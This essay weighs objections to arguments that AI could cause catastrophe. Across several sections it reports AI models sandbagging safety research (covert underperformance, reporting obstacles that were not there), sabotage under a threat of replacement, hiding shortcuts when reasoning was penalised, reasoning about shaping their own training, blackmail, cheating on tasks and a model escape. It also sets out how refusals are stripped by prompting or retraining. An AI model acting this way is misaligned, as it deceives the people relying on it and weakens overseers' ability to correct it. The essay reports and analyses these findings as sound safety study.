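The other objection is that training might give AI a set of habits, each of which applies only in certain situations, rather than an overall goal to maximise. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that capable AI will probably be able to plan, because planning is useful, and that habits can include seeking power if training rewarded it. But they concede that systems with limited goals, or with habits instead of a single aim, may be less likely to seek extreme power.

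Given that concession, instrumental convergence can't settle the matter by itself. We also need to know what goals and habits training produces.

### Does alignment training work?

Some of the evidence is reassuring. In 2025, OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research tested models for "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. Extra training reduced covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% of tests to 0.4%. Rare serious failures remained, and the model may have behaved better partly because it recognised the tests.

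Google DeepMind's *Gram* (2026) tested Gemini models in 17 simulated jobs that gave them a reason to commit sabotage. The models misbehaved in about 2–3% of runs, in many of these cases because they role-played too much or were too eager to finish the task. In one scenario, a model had to summarise a budget that recommended replacing it. Removing a sentence about wiping the model's weights reduced sabotage from 6.2% to 0.2%. The model therefore responded to a threat to its existence, but it may have been following a cue in a story rather than acting on a lasting wish to survive.

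Google's newer Gemini 4 Argon did well too. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that it didn't sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, though it occasionally tried to game its grading during training. Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* describes the model as relatively well aligned by ordinary measures, but it notices tests much more often than its predecessors did. Argon once reasoned that it mustn't hijack a compiler (a program that turns code into working software) because it would become a famous example of deceptive AI in a research paper. It behaved well, but for a reason that might not apply when no researcher is watching.

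Dragan and Popa also describe a mistake that shows how training can hide a problem. Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone reading only the written reasoning would have thought the training had worked. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise its models' reasoning.

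OpenAI published more worrying evidence in November 2026. Some of its researchers had noticed that GPT-6 Astra did poor work on safety research, abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. One project, a test of whether models commit sabotage, made no progress for days until the researcher switched to another model.

IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* explains how OpenAI checked this. OpenAI built pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content and changed only the names, comments and documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like research on making AI more capable. Astra completed 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme in the safety version and 16% in the other. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no difference. To look for the cause of the gap, OpenAI then removed several kinds of attempt.

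| Attempts removed | Remaining gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Open refusals | 5 |
| Open refusals, and attempts in which the model wrote that it would secretly withhold help | 4.7 |
| All of these, and attempts in which it expressed even a brief ethical doubt | 0.75 |

The gap almost disappears in the last row, so ethical doubts seem to accompany the poor work even when the model never writes down a decision to hold back. Telling Astra to be careful widened the gap by 50%. OpenAI found no evidence that the model was hiding its abilities or strategically obstructing safety research. It thinks excessive caution is the simplest explanation, though it can't rule out motives that never appear in the model's reasoning.

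AI researchers disagree about what the result means. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes an OpenAI employee known online as roon, who thinks the model is uncomfortable with tasks such as training other models to break their rules. The researcher Neel Nanda replies that an aligned model would tell the user it didn't want to help. Both can be right, because a model may have no hostile plan and still deceive the people relying on it.

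The result supports Pinker's view that AI has no drive to dominate, but counts against the claim that training makes it trustworthy. The gap was close to zero when reinforcement learning began and grew to six points during training. In one test, one of OpenAI's automatic graders also rated secret withholding above both refusing openly and doing the work, although OpenAI couldn't establish that this caused the behaviour.

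Apollo Research's *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* describes a finding from October 2026 that is similarly hard to classify. The Chinese model occasionally reasoned, without prompting, about how its actions during training would shape future models. It seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted. Apollo warns that the same reasoning could lead a model to preserve bad goals, which developers would then struggle to correct by further training.

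Later OpenAI models don't show steady improvement either. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions, but its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, was more capable and worse at staying within the limits that users set. OpenAI cancelled that model's release, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the next models scored about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more often left out known obstacles when reporting on their work. In Bensinger's *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says that progress in intelligence doesn't guarantee progress in alignment.

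Cancelling a release is reassuring because it shows that a company can catch a problem and act on it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes another case, where the company paused internal access to a model that worked on tasks for long periods, built new tests from its failures and then restored limited use. This kind of correction works as long as the failures are visible and people can still pause the model.

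Pinker's objection fairly describes current models, which don't appear to seek power for its own sake. It is much less reassuring about more capable models, because developers can't yet reliably predict what habits training will produce, and an unwanted habit can be dangerous without resembling human ambition. If the objection is right, AI takeover is much less likely, but the other four routes to catastrophe are still possible.

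### How many people want mass death?

Suppose one person in ten million, or about 800 people worldwide, wants to cause mass death. If one person in 10,000 has the skills and resources to do it, and malice and skill are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 0.08, so there would probably be none.

This objection denies two premises of the argument about small groups: that a group willing to cause mass death will get access to a capable AI, and that it will succeed at the physical work. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo illustrates how hard that work is. It had money, laboratories and trained scientists, yet its 1993 release of anthrax in Tokyo caused no known illnesses. Its nerve gas attack on the city's underground two years later killed more than a dozen people, far fewer than the cult had hoped.

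The best direct evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026), a trial that randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. The participants attempted a series of real laboratory tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus. About 5% of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those without it, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

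These results make it less likely that the models of mid-2025 could turn an ordinary person into a competent virologist. They fit earlier studies cited by Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, in which people with access to a language model did not produce significantly more workable plans for a biological attack. But those studies examined only plans, while Hong and colleagues tested hands-on work.

The trial can't show that AI gives no help, because only four or five people in each group finished the core tasks. When the researchers pooled the results from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have lowered the chance of success by about a quarter, or more than doubled it.

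The trial also tested old models on beginners. By November 2026, models had improved for more than a year, and OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for biological and chemical capabilities. Amodei was worried about someone with a science degree who gets patient help for months, and that person starts with more skill than most beginners. A group could also divide the work. We don't know how a trial with current models and slightly better-trained people would turn out, and finding out would be more useful than arguing further about the old trial.

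The two halves of the objection also depend on each other. If AI gave the necessary skill to one person in ten instead of one in 10,000, the expected number of people with both the skill and the wish to kill would rise from 0.08 to 80. Malice would be as rare as before, but its rarity would no longer offer much protection, since one success might be enough. The objection is therefore strong only while the practical work stays difficult. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect the work to become easier if future AI can control robots that do laboratory work.

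Even if no one wanted to commit mass murder, a laboratory accident could still happen, and the other four routes would be almost unaffected. A dictator usually wants to keep his subjects alive, and the companies that replace their workers with AI don't want to hurt anyone.

### Who would stop a seizure of power?

In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Members got past the troops and voted within hours to end martial law. A special forces commander later testified that he had not carried out an order to drag members out of the building. In April 2025, the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office and observed that the reluctance of soldiers and police had helped parliament act.

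The objection to the seizure-of-power argument is that, contrary to its fourth premise, institutions and officials would stop a would-be ruler. Yoon's case supports this, since parliament, a court and disobedient officials all helped stop him. The objection is also that a would-be ruler could not get far enough ahead of every rival. This has some support too, since even models that anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones.

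Patel gives a more general reason for doubt in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*. He argues that power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work together. Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard his government as legitimate. Someone with a brilliant AI adviser but no legitimacy would still need people to cooperate.

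The reply is that AI could replace the people whose cooperation rulers need, starting with soldiers and officials. The South Korean commander could disobey because Yoon depended on him. A court's judgement also has no effect unless somebody carries it out. So the objection describes today's governments well, but it gets weaker each time a government gives an AI system a job in which a person could have refused an illegal order.

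Foreign rivals offer only partial protection, since evenly matched powers can each still repress their own people. Rivals may even make the danger worse, because a government that fears falling behind has a reason to automate its army quickly, which removes soldiers who could refuse orders.

AI systems might themselves refuse to take part in a coup. Astra's hidden reluctance suggests that a model can hold back from work it finds ethically doubtful, even when its user is the company that built it. Nobody should rely on this, because the work Astra held back from was legitimate safety research, and a ruler who controls a model can retrain it. Still, developers might be able to train AI to openly refuse illegal orders from anyone, including themselves, which would keep some of the protection human officials provide after their work is automated.

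If courts and officials would always stop a person from seizing power illegally, they might also hinder an AI system that needed people's cooperation to take over. They would do little against a system that could act without that cooperation, and nothing against a pathogen. They also wouldn't prevent gradual disempowerment, in which nobody breaks the law and officials have no illegal order to refuse.

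### Would institutions go on serving people who do no work?

People can do well without being economically useful. In rich democracies, most people over 70 have stopped working, yet governments pay for their pensions and health care, partly because older people vote in large numbers. If AI did all the work, everyone might live somewhat like pensioners today. People who own homes and shares might also become richer as AI made the economy more productive.

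This version of the objection denies the third premise of gradual disempowerment, that institutions serve people less as they need people less. Norway seems to support the objection, since it has remained a democracy despite its large oil revenues and saves much of the money in a public fund. It already had strong institutions when it found the oil, which suggests that rich countries might also keep theirs if they prepare before AI replaces most workers.

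But neither example fully tests the premise, because no country has ever been able to do without nearly all of its people. Pensioners depend on a government that still needs everyone else, and many of its officials and voters expect to grow old themselves. Norway still needs teachers, engineers, soldiers and taxpayers outside the oil industry.

Property would also protect some people much better than others. The poorer half of American households owns only about 2.5% of the country's household wealth, so most of them couldn't live on what they own. Shares in an AI company have value only while courts uphold the owner's rights, and votes matter only while officials respect the result. If gradual disempowerment weakens those institutions, people can't rely on property and votes to prevent it. They would have to use both to protect the institutions while they still have influence.

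A simpler version of the objection, that people will keep their jobs, denies the first premise instead. *1m+ missing jobs* (Axios, November 2026) offers some evidence on this. It describes a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The gap came from companies not hiring people rather than from layoffs.

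The report names AI only as a possible cause, and higher interest rates or too much hiring after the pandemic could explain part of the gap. The missing jobs are about 1% of American employment, which is compatible both with an ordinary change in the kinds of work people do and with the first years of gradual disempowerment. If someone cites the 4.4 million as evidence that new jobs will appear, those who expect AI to replace nearly everyone can answer that it has started with office work.

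Tests of AI agents on paid work suggest their abilities are changing faster than employment. The Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects and counts how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded 2.5% of the time. Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. But remote projects leave out most physical work and most jobs that depend on long relationships, so these scores don't show that people are about to become unnecessary.

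Employment figures alone can't settle the question, because gradual disempowerment is about influence. The objection would look much weaker if wages fell as a share of national income and governments also became less responsive to people who had lost their jobs. It would look stronger if unemployment rose but voters won generous support and kept it.

If people did keep their jobs, that would also help against two other routes to catastrophe. Workers could still strike against a would-be ruler, and a society whose people were practised at their jobs could manage better when AI failed. Keeping property and votes without work would help less in both cases. Neither keeping work nor keeping property and votes would do much to stop an AI takeover or an engineered disease.

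### When AI obeys the wrong person

Solving one problem can make another worse, and alignment is the clearest example. As Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue, obedient AI is less likely to take over but easier to misuse. A would-be ruler needs obedient AI because a plan with many steps will fail if the AI stops following instructions halfway.

Whether people can avoid this trade-off depends partly on whom the AI is aligned with. An AI that served only its operators could harm everyone else without violating any of its goals. An AI that gave weight to everyone whose interests matter morally would leave nobody out. Alignment can also be partial. An AI might be safe enough not to seize power itself and also refuse to help a person seize it.

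Many current techniques make an AI easier for anyone to control. Developers commonly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, using ratings from people or from another model. Helpfulness and honesty make a model more useful to a terrorist as well as to a doctor. Harmlessness training is meant to keep the terrorist from benefiting, but a small amount of further training can undo it.

Another technique, representation engineering, changes a model's internal activity to make it, for example, more honest or less inclined to seek power. It can also push a model in the opposite direction. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" acknowledges that its method, in which a model rather than people gives the feedback, could also make harmful systems easier to train.

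What a malicious person can do depends on their access to the model:

- Anyone who can send messages to a model can try to trick it out of refusing.
- Anyone with permission to train it further can try to remove its refusals.
- Anyone who has the model itself can do both, and can also alter its internal activity.

Developers have all three kinds of access from the beginning, so safeguards against users do little to stop a developer who wants to seize power.

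Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are right that this is a trade-off, but it is more severe for some improvements than for others. Astra secretly withheld help with training models to evade monitors. OpenAI could fix this by making the model help with everything, but that would also help malicious users evade monitors. Or it could train the model to refuse openly, which would make it more trustworthy without making it more obedient. Researchers would then know they needed another tool, and malicious users would still get no help.

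AI models have recently failed by obeying too much as well as too little. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes leading models that assisted fraud and others that sabotaged code. Training a model to follow instructions more faithfully might reduce the sabotage, but it wouldn't stop the model from helping a fraudster.

### Should some alignment research stop?

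Stephen Casper, a computer scientist joining Harvard as a professor of public policy, draws a more radical conclusion from the same problem. On Shapira's podcast, he said he would like to halt research on aligning superintelligent systems with their creators' goals. He worries less about rogue superintelligence than about a handful of companies controlling extremely powerful AI while the public grows too weak to resist them. If that happens, research that makes AI follow its creators' goals more closely would give those companies more power.

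Casper supports pausing AI development, and he doesn't oppose all safety research. He works on safeguards for open-weight models that would still work after someone tried to retrain the models on harmful data. Such a safeguard limits what any user can make the model do, so it reduces the risk from small groups without giving the model's owner more control.

Shapira's immediate objection was practical. People who want a pause already have a difficult case to make, and he thinks alignment teams are doing too little. Telling the public that alignment teams' work is harmful would make the case for a pause harder.

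A stronger reply is that halting the research wouldn't stop companies from building superintelligence. If they went ahead, they would understand even less about how to align it, and the risk of takeover would rise. If governments paused development, halting the research would waste time that researchers could use to prepare. Casper's position is most convincing if takeover is much less likely than tyranny, or if better alignment mainly encourages companies to build dangerous systems sooner.

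Casper's objection also fits some kinds of alignment research better than others. Work on detecting deception, or on getting a model to refuse openly, helps outsiders check what a company has built. The objection applies better to methods that make a model pursue its owner's wishes more precisely, whatever those wishes are. But a single method can serve both purposes, so the two kinds would be hard to separate in practice.

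### Who should have the strongest models?

The same conflict appears in decisions about access. The Standard's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* reports that Google first released Gemini 4 Argon only to vetted cyber security experts, to keep hackers from misusing it. Google also gave the US government early access. This kind of centralised control hinders small groups.

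Restricting access to AI models also gives whoever controls that access a great deal of power. A government that can order companies to cut off dangerous users can order them to cut off its opponents. Outsiders can't easily check a model they've never been allowed to use, so they may not discover that somebody has given it a secret loyalty. Reliance on the same few models also makes abrupt collapse more likely.

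Open release has nearly the opposite effects. Once people have downloaded a model, no ruler can switch off every copy, and independent researchers can study it. But attackers can use it too. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage cyberattacks and refused none of the offensive tasks. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a different set of tests. The most dangerous abilities may therefore still be limited to closed models, though not for long if open ones are only months behind.

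Open release also offers less protection from tyranny than it may seem to. A ruler can download the same model, remove its refusals and use it for surveillance. A ruler with 1,000 times as many chips as the opposition can run about 1,000 times as many copies, so equal access to models doesn't create equal power unless people also have equal access to computers.

Some arrangements would reduce both dangers. For example, a government could give courts, legislators and opposition parties their own access to the strongest models without publishing them. Terrorists still couldn't download the models, and the head of government would have less of an advantage over the institutions meant to check executive power. This would work only if the head of government couldn't cut off that access in a crisis.

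The table shows how each objection would affect each route if its claim were true. The last two rows cover centralised control and open release, which people often offer as reasons not to worry. "Strengthens" means the claim would make the route more likely.

| Objection | AI takeover | Destruction by a small group | Seizure of power | Abrupt collapse | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
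| AI has no drive to dominate | Weakens | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Training makes AI do what its user wants | Weakens | Strengthens, unless refusals hold | Strengthens | Weakens, by preventing some malfunctions | Strengthens, because obedient AI is easier to hand work to |
| Few people want mass death, and fewer have the skill | No effect | Weakens | No effect | No effect: an accident could start it | No effect |
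| Rival powers, courts and officials would stop a usurper | Weakens, if the AI needs people's cooperation | No effect | Weakens | No effect | No effect |
| People will keep their work, property and votes | No effect | No effect | Weakens, if the ruler still needs workers | Weakens, if people stay practised at their jobs | Weakens |
| A few trusted organisations will control the strongest AI | Weakens, if they check it more carefully | Weakens | Strengthens | Strengthens, through reliance on the same models | No effect: firms can still replace people |
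| Everyone will have the strongest AI | Strengthens, because nobody can withdraw a misaligned model | Strengthens | Weakens, if people also have enough chips | Strengthens through easier attacks, though a wider variety of models would help | Strengthens, because cheap AI replaces people sooner |

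## Handling objections that deny no premise

An objection denies no premise if it could be correct even when every premise of every argument is true. One example is the complaint that AI companies gain from talk of catastrophe, since a company can profit from warning people about a real danger. The objection that AI will never seek power is different because it denies a premise of the AI takeover argument.

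A single article often contains both kinds of objection. In *Is there a '10%' chance AI kills us all*, the oncologist Vinay Prasad compares warnings about AI with earlier failed prophecies, and this comparison denies no premise. He also argues that a virus would have to become both deadlier and more transmissible without evolving into a milder form, which he says happened to COVID-19 with the Omicron variant. This claim denies a premise of the argument about small groups, and it could be right even if the comparison with old prophecies is worthless.

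### Claims that nobody can test

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that no evidence could refute Yudkowsky and Soares's case. The three founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. They accept that demanding a hostile superintelligence as proof would be unreasonable, but they think a theory about how training shapes AI should also make predictions that researchers can check on weaker systems.

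Yudkowsky and Soares argue that current training methods give AI alien preferences. In their view, a model's friendly behaviour is weak evidence of its motives, because companies trained it to act that way. Barnett and his co-founders reply that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office could also be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares do list bad behaviour by real models, such as blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and his co-founders answer that all of this is recognisably human, so it counts against alien motives.

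This answers Yudkowsky and Soares well, but AI takeover doesn't require alien motives, only unintended goals that lead AI to seek power. One reader of the essay pointed out that a superintelligent human with ordinary selfish preferences would also be dangerous. Another argued that some dangerous behaviour may appear only in very capable systems. That may be true, but it only explains why the evidence is missing. If optimists and pessimists both expect today's models to behave well, good behaviour can't show which side is right about later models.

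The essay also denies some premises, with claims that need evidence of their own. Barnett and his co-founders expect developers to get roughly what they train for, because training adjusts a neural network directly, whereas evolution can shape a brain only through genes. They also expect AI to gain power gradually. They think it will pass through a stage where, like Microsoft today, it is too powerful to switch off easily but can't take over the world, and people can still correct mistakes.

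The objection that the claims are untestable applies much more to a future superintelligence than to cyberattacks. Researchers have measured how well models exploit software flaws and how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. The laboratory trial with novices tested part of the argument about biological weapons. But no measurement covers the last step of any route to catastrophe, which is that humanity would never recover.

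Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) make an academic version of the objection. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and concluded that the papers describe futures nobody can prove or disprove, only judge as more or less plausible. They found many bold claims with little support, and few papers that considered infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. They recommend shifting research from the worst possible outcomes to the conditions such futures would require.

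Their advice is sensible and applies to every route, but their criticism is less general. They searched in September 2024, before Kulveit and colleagues published "Gradual Disempowerment", and used terms such as "rogue AI" and "uncontrollable AI", which favour papers about AI takeover.

### Predictions that failed

Prasad recalls a promise that by 2015 doctors would use genomics to choose a patient's blood pressure pill. He asks whether AI is another Y2K, the fear that computers would fail when the year 2000 began. The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* cites OpenAI's GPT-2 model, which the company said in 2019 was too dangerous to release. OpenAI later released it, and nothing terrible happened.

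The quiet New Year in 2000 does not by itself show that the Y2K warnings were exaggerated, because governments and companies had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs beforehand. The warnings probably were exaggerated, though, since some countries that did much less to prepare also had few problems.

Anyone alive to check the record will find that every past prediction of human extinction failed, whether the danger was slight or serious. Predictions of smaller disasters are different, because people would survive to see them come true. People have predicted since the nineteenth century that machines would cause permanent mass unemployment, and new jobs have kept appearing. The record therefore counts more heavily against the first steps of gradual disempowerment than against extinction, although earlier machines replaced a much narrower range of human abilities.

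The record can also mislead. The same newspaper column mentioned GPT-2 while discussing Anthropic's warning about Claude Mythos Preview, though it called the evidence about Mythos unsettling. Mythos's results in Project Glasswing soon showed that anyone who had dismissed the warning because of GPT-2 was wrong about what the model could do.

Some researchers in the 1950s expected machines with human-like thought within a couple of decades, which was far too early. More recently, sceptics named limits that AI soon passed. This history is a good reason to distrust both confident dates for AI progress and confident claims about its limits.

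### Warnings that suit the companies

Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that when people in the industry say their products could wipe out humanity, they mean that their work is supremely important and deserves enormous investment. Serazio's *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) agrees that extinction warnings can advertise a technology's power. Prasad adds that frightening the public could lead to regulations that keep competitors out, though he thinks the people giving the warnings believe them.

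Smith (2026), in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, doubts that talk of extinction helps sell AI. He imagines a salesman offering a microwave that cooks perfectly but paralyses its owners and may destroy the human race. Swoboda and colleagues note that funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they find no evidence that talk of extinction caused the rise and think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. They also note that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products.

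These replies weaken the charge without disposing of it, because a message that repels customers may still impress investors. But even if companies do exaggerate, the effect on what we should believe is limited. Suppose that 10 of 100 new models are dangerous:

- If companies warn about 80% of the dangerous models and 80% of the safe ones, they give 80 warnings, of which 8 are correct. A model with a warning has a 10% chance of being dangerous, the same as any other model.
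- If they warn about 80% of the dangerous models but only 40% of the safe ones, they give 44 warnings, of which 8 are correct. A model with a warning has an 18% chance of being dangerous.

In the first case the warnings are worthless, but 10% of the models are still dangerous. To learn which ones, we need evidence from people who don't profit from the answer, such as government testers. The same caution applies to reassurance. Barnett and his co-founders run an AI company, so they have a motive to play down the danger, but that doesn't make their arguments wrong.

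The science writer Philip Ball argued in Prospect in October 2026 that the dispute is really about framing rather than probabilities. In his view, the industry has exploited a long history of stories about artificial beings, going back to Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), and has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose technology most people can't understand. He thinks the media then treat critics from other fields as mere sceptics. He also considers AGI an arbitrary collection of abilities that companies can measure and sell.

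We can test how much an argument depends on its framing by restating it without the suspect words. In Breakthrough Journal, two longtime critics of environmental doom predictions do this with the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. They see little evidence that OpenAI's models acted of their own volition. In their account, training had rewarded cheating that went undetected, and OpenAI then gave the models impossible tasks, a huge computing budget and a poorly secured test environment, with its usual safeguards switched off. The attack still happened, even when it is described without attributing desires to the models.

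The charge of self-interest is weakest against the argument about seizure of power, since a company gains little by warning that its own leaders might become tyrants. Ball himself says the industry's growing power over society is one of his biggest concerns. If he is right, his objection partly supports the arguments about seizure of power and gradual disempowerment.

### Distraction from present harm

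In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) says that constant attention to the end of the world has made AI's real risks worse. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct this objection as an argument with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, helps companies turn public debate towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. The second is that these effects distract people from the harm AI already does, such as biased decisions, misinformation and loss of privacy.

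Swoboda and colleagues find both premises largely unsupported. Politicians continued to legislate on present problems. California's governor, for example, signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed a 2024 bill on catastrophic risk from the largest models. They accept that some trade-offs are real, because work on one kind of risk may not reduce another. But attention to one danger doesn't always reduce attention to the rest.

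Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives make the public less concerned about present harm. In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, participants saw headlines about existential risk, present harm or AI's benefits, or no headlines at all. Headlines about existential risk made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harm, which people considered more likely throughout. There was weak evidence in one experiment that they slightly lowered people's ratings of the impact of present harm, but a larger experiment did not replicate this. The experiments measured opinions just after people read a few headlines, so they can't show where governments and charities spend their money over several years.

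People who make one catastrophe argument can also call another a distraction. Writers in *Breakthrough Journal*, for example, think the focus on misalignment has taken attention from the more obvious danger that people will misuse AI. It is harder to call gradual disempowerment a distraction, because its early stages would include present problems such as lost jobs and the growing power of technology companies.

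The objection that other problems deserve more resources could be right without lowering the probability of catastrophe. A hospital may be wise to spend more on a common infection than on a rare one, but that decision doesn't make the rare infection less likely. If people neglected defences against catastrophe as a result, the risk might rise.

### What divides the experts

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about 10% of the 1,090 people Field emailed. About two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. They rated their familiarity with eight technical terms and their agreement with nine statements, before and after reading one of four short texts.

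The answers formed two clusters. Some experts saw AI as a controllable tool that would have no goals of its own and that people could always turn off, and they thought others overstated the catastrophic risks. The rest saw it as an uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. Even so, 77% of the whole sample agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

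Respondents' views differed depending on how familiar they were with ideas from safety research. Of those who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15% thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of those who didn't know it. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement.

His evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. Worry may also lead people to read about safety, rather than reading leading them to worry. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme, and the texts barely changed anyone's mind. The split between tool and agent also mainly concerns AI takeover. One respondent complained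 that people worry about rogue AI when the danger is slow damage to society.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an older project that tested whether long discussion would bring the two sides together. The project ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023, with 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting events. The concerned participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement.

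| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than people at over 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being because of AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

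The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. They looked for questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their minds, but the answer to one of the best would close only about 5% of the gap on average. The sceptics cared most about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power, while the concerned group cared most about progress in alignment. A strong question for both was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026 resembles the demonstrations the sceptics wanted, though people contained it.

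Much of the remaining disagreement was about premises. The groups differed over how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of conversations on Lex Fridman's podcast, likewise finds that people disagree mainly about causes and forecasts rather than morals.

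The two groups also had different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived.

### Why doubt doesn't make a risk small

An objection to how people support an argument can remove a reason to believe its conclusion. Each person's estimate of the probability of catastrophe then returns to what it would have been without that reason. That may be close to zero for someone who expects slow change, but still high for someone who thinks a more capable species usually displaces a less capable one.

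Someone persuaded by these objections should be less sure of both high estimates of the risk and estimates near zero. If nobody can forecast what a superintelligence would do, then nobody can forecast that it would be harmless. Many past predictions of AI's limits were also poor.

Price (2024) argues in *Big bang, low bar* that this uncertainty matters most where the possible harm is greatest. The worse a disaster would be, the less likely it must be for us to safely ignore it. In 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could damage seals on the space shuttle *Challenger*, but managers overruled them, and seven people died. NASA's managers had aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the real risk at about one in 100. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident in ten million flights, and Price thinks a danger to the whole species should be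 at least that unlikely.

One objection to Price's rule is that it would let anyone block any project by describing a sufficiently terrible disaster. He replies that experts' estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are far from tiny. This reply is less persuasive to someone who distrusts those estimates because nobody can test them, but distrusting an estimate of one in ten doesn't give them evidence for one in ten million. To justify a figure anywhere near that low, they would need evidence against the premises themselves, such as evidence of a lasting limit on what AI can do or of safeguards that still work on models far more capable than today's.

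## Calculating how much an objection lowers the total risk

Someone who becomes convinced that AI will never seek power should worry less about AI, but how much less depends on how likely they think the other catastrophes are. A simple formula gives the size of the reduction.

Let s be the probability that the premises shared by the three arguments are true, for example that AI becomes much more capable while defences stay weak. Let r₁, r₂ and r₃ be the chances of a catastrophe through misalignment, misuse and collapse if those premises are true. The total risk is

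s × [1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃)]

The product of the three terms in round brackets is the chance of avoiding all three catastrophes, so the expression in square brackets is the chance of at least one. Misuse here includes destruction by a small group and seizure of power, and collapse includes gradual disempowerment. The formula assumes that the three catastrophes are independent if the shared premises are true.

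The inputs that follow are illustrative, because nobody has measured them. Suppose s is 40%, r₁ is 10%, and r₂ and r₃ are 5% each. The chance of avoiding all three catastrophes is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 81.2%, so the chance of at least one is about 18.8%. Multiplying that by s, 40%, gives a total risk of about 7.5%.

| Change | Total risk | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5% | |
| Halve s | 3.8% | 50% |
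| Halve r₁ (misalignment) | 5.7% | 24% |
| Remove r₁ | 3.9% | 48% |
| Halve r₂ (misuse) | 6.7% | 11% |
| Remove r₂ | 5.8% | 23% |

With these numbers, proving that misaligned AI could never cause a catastrophe would leave more than half of the total risk, about as much as halving the probability of the shared premises would.

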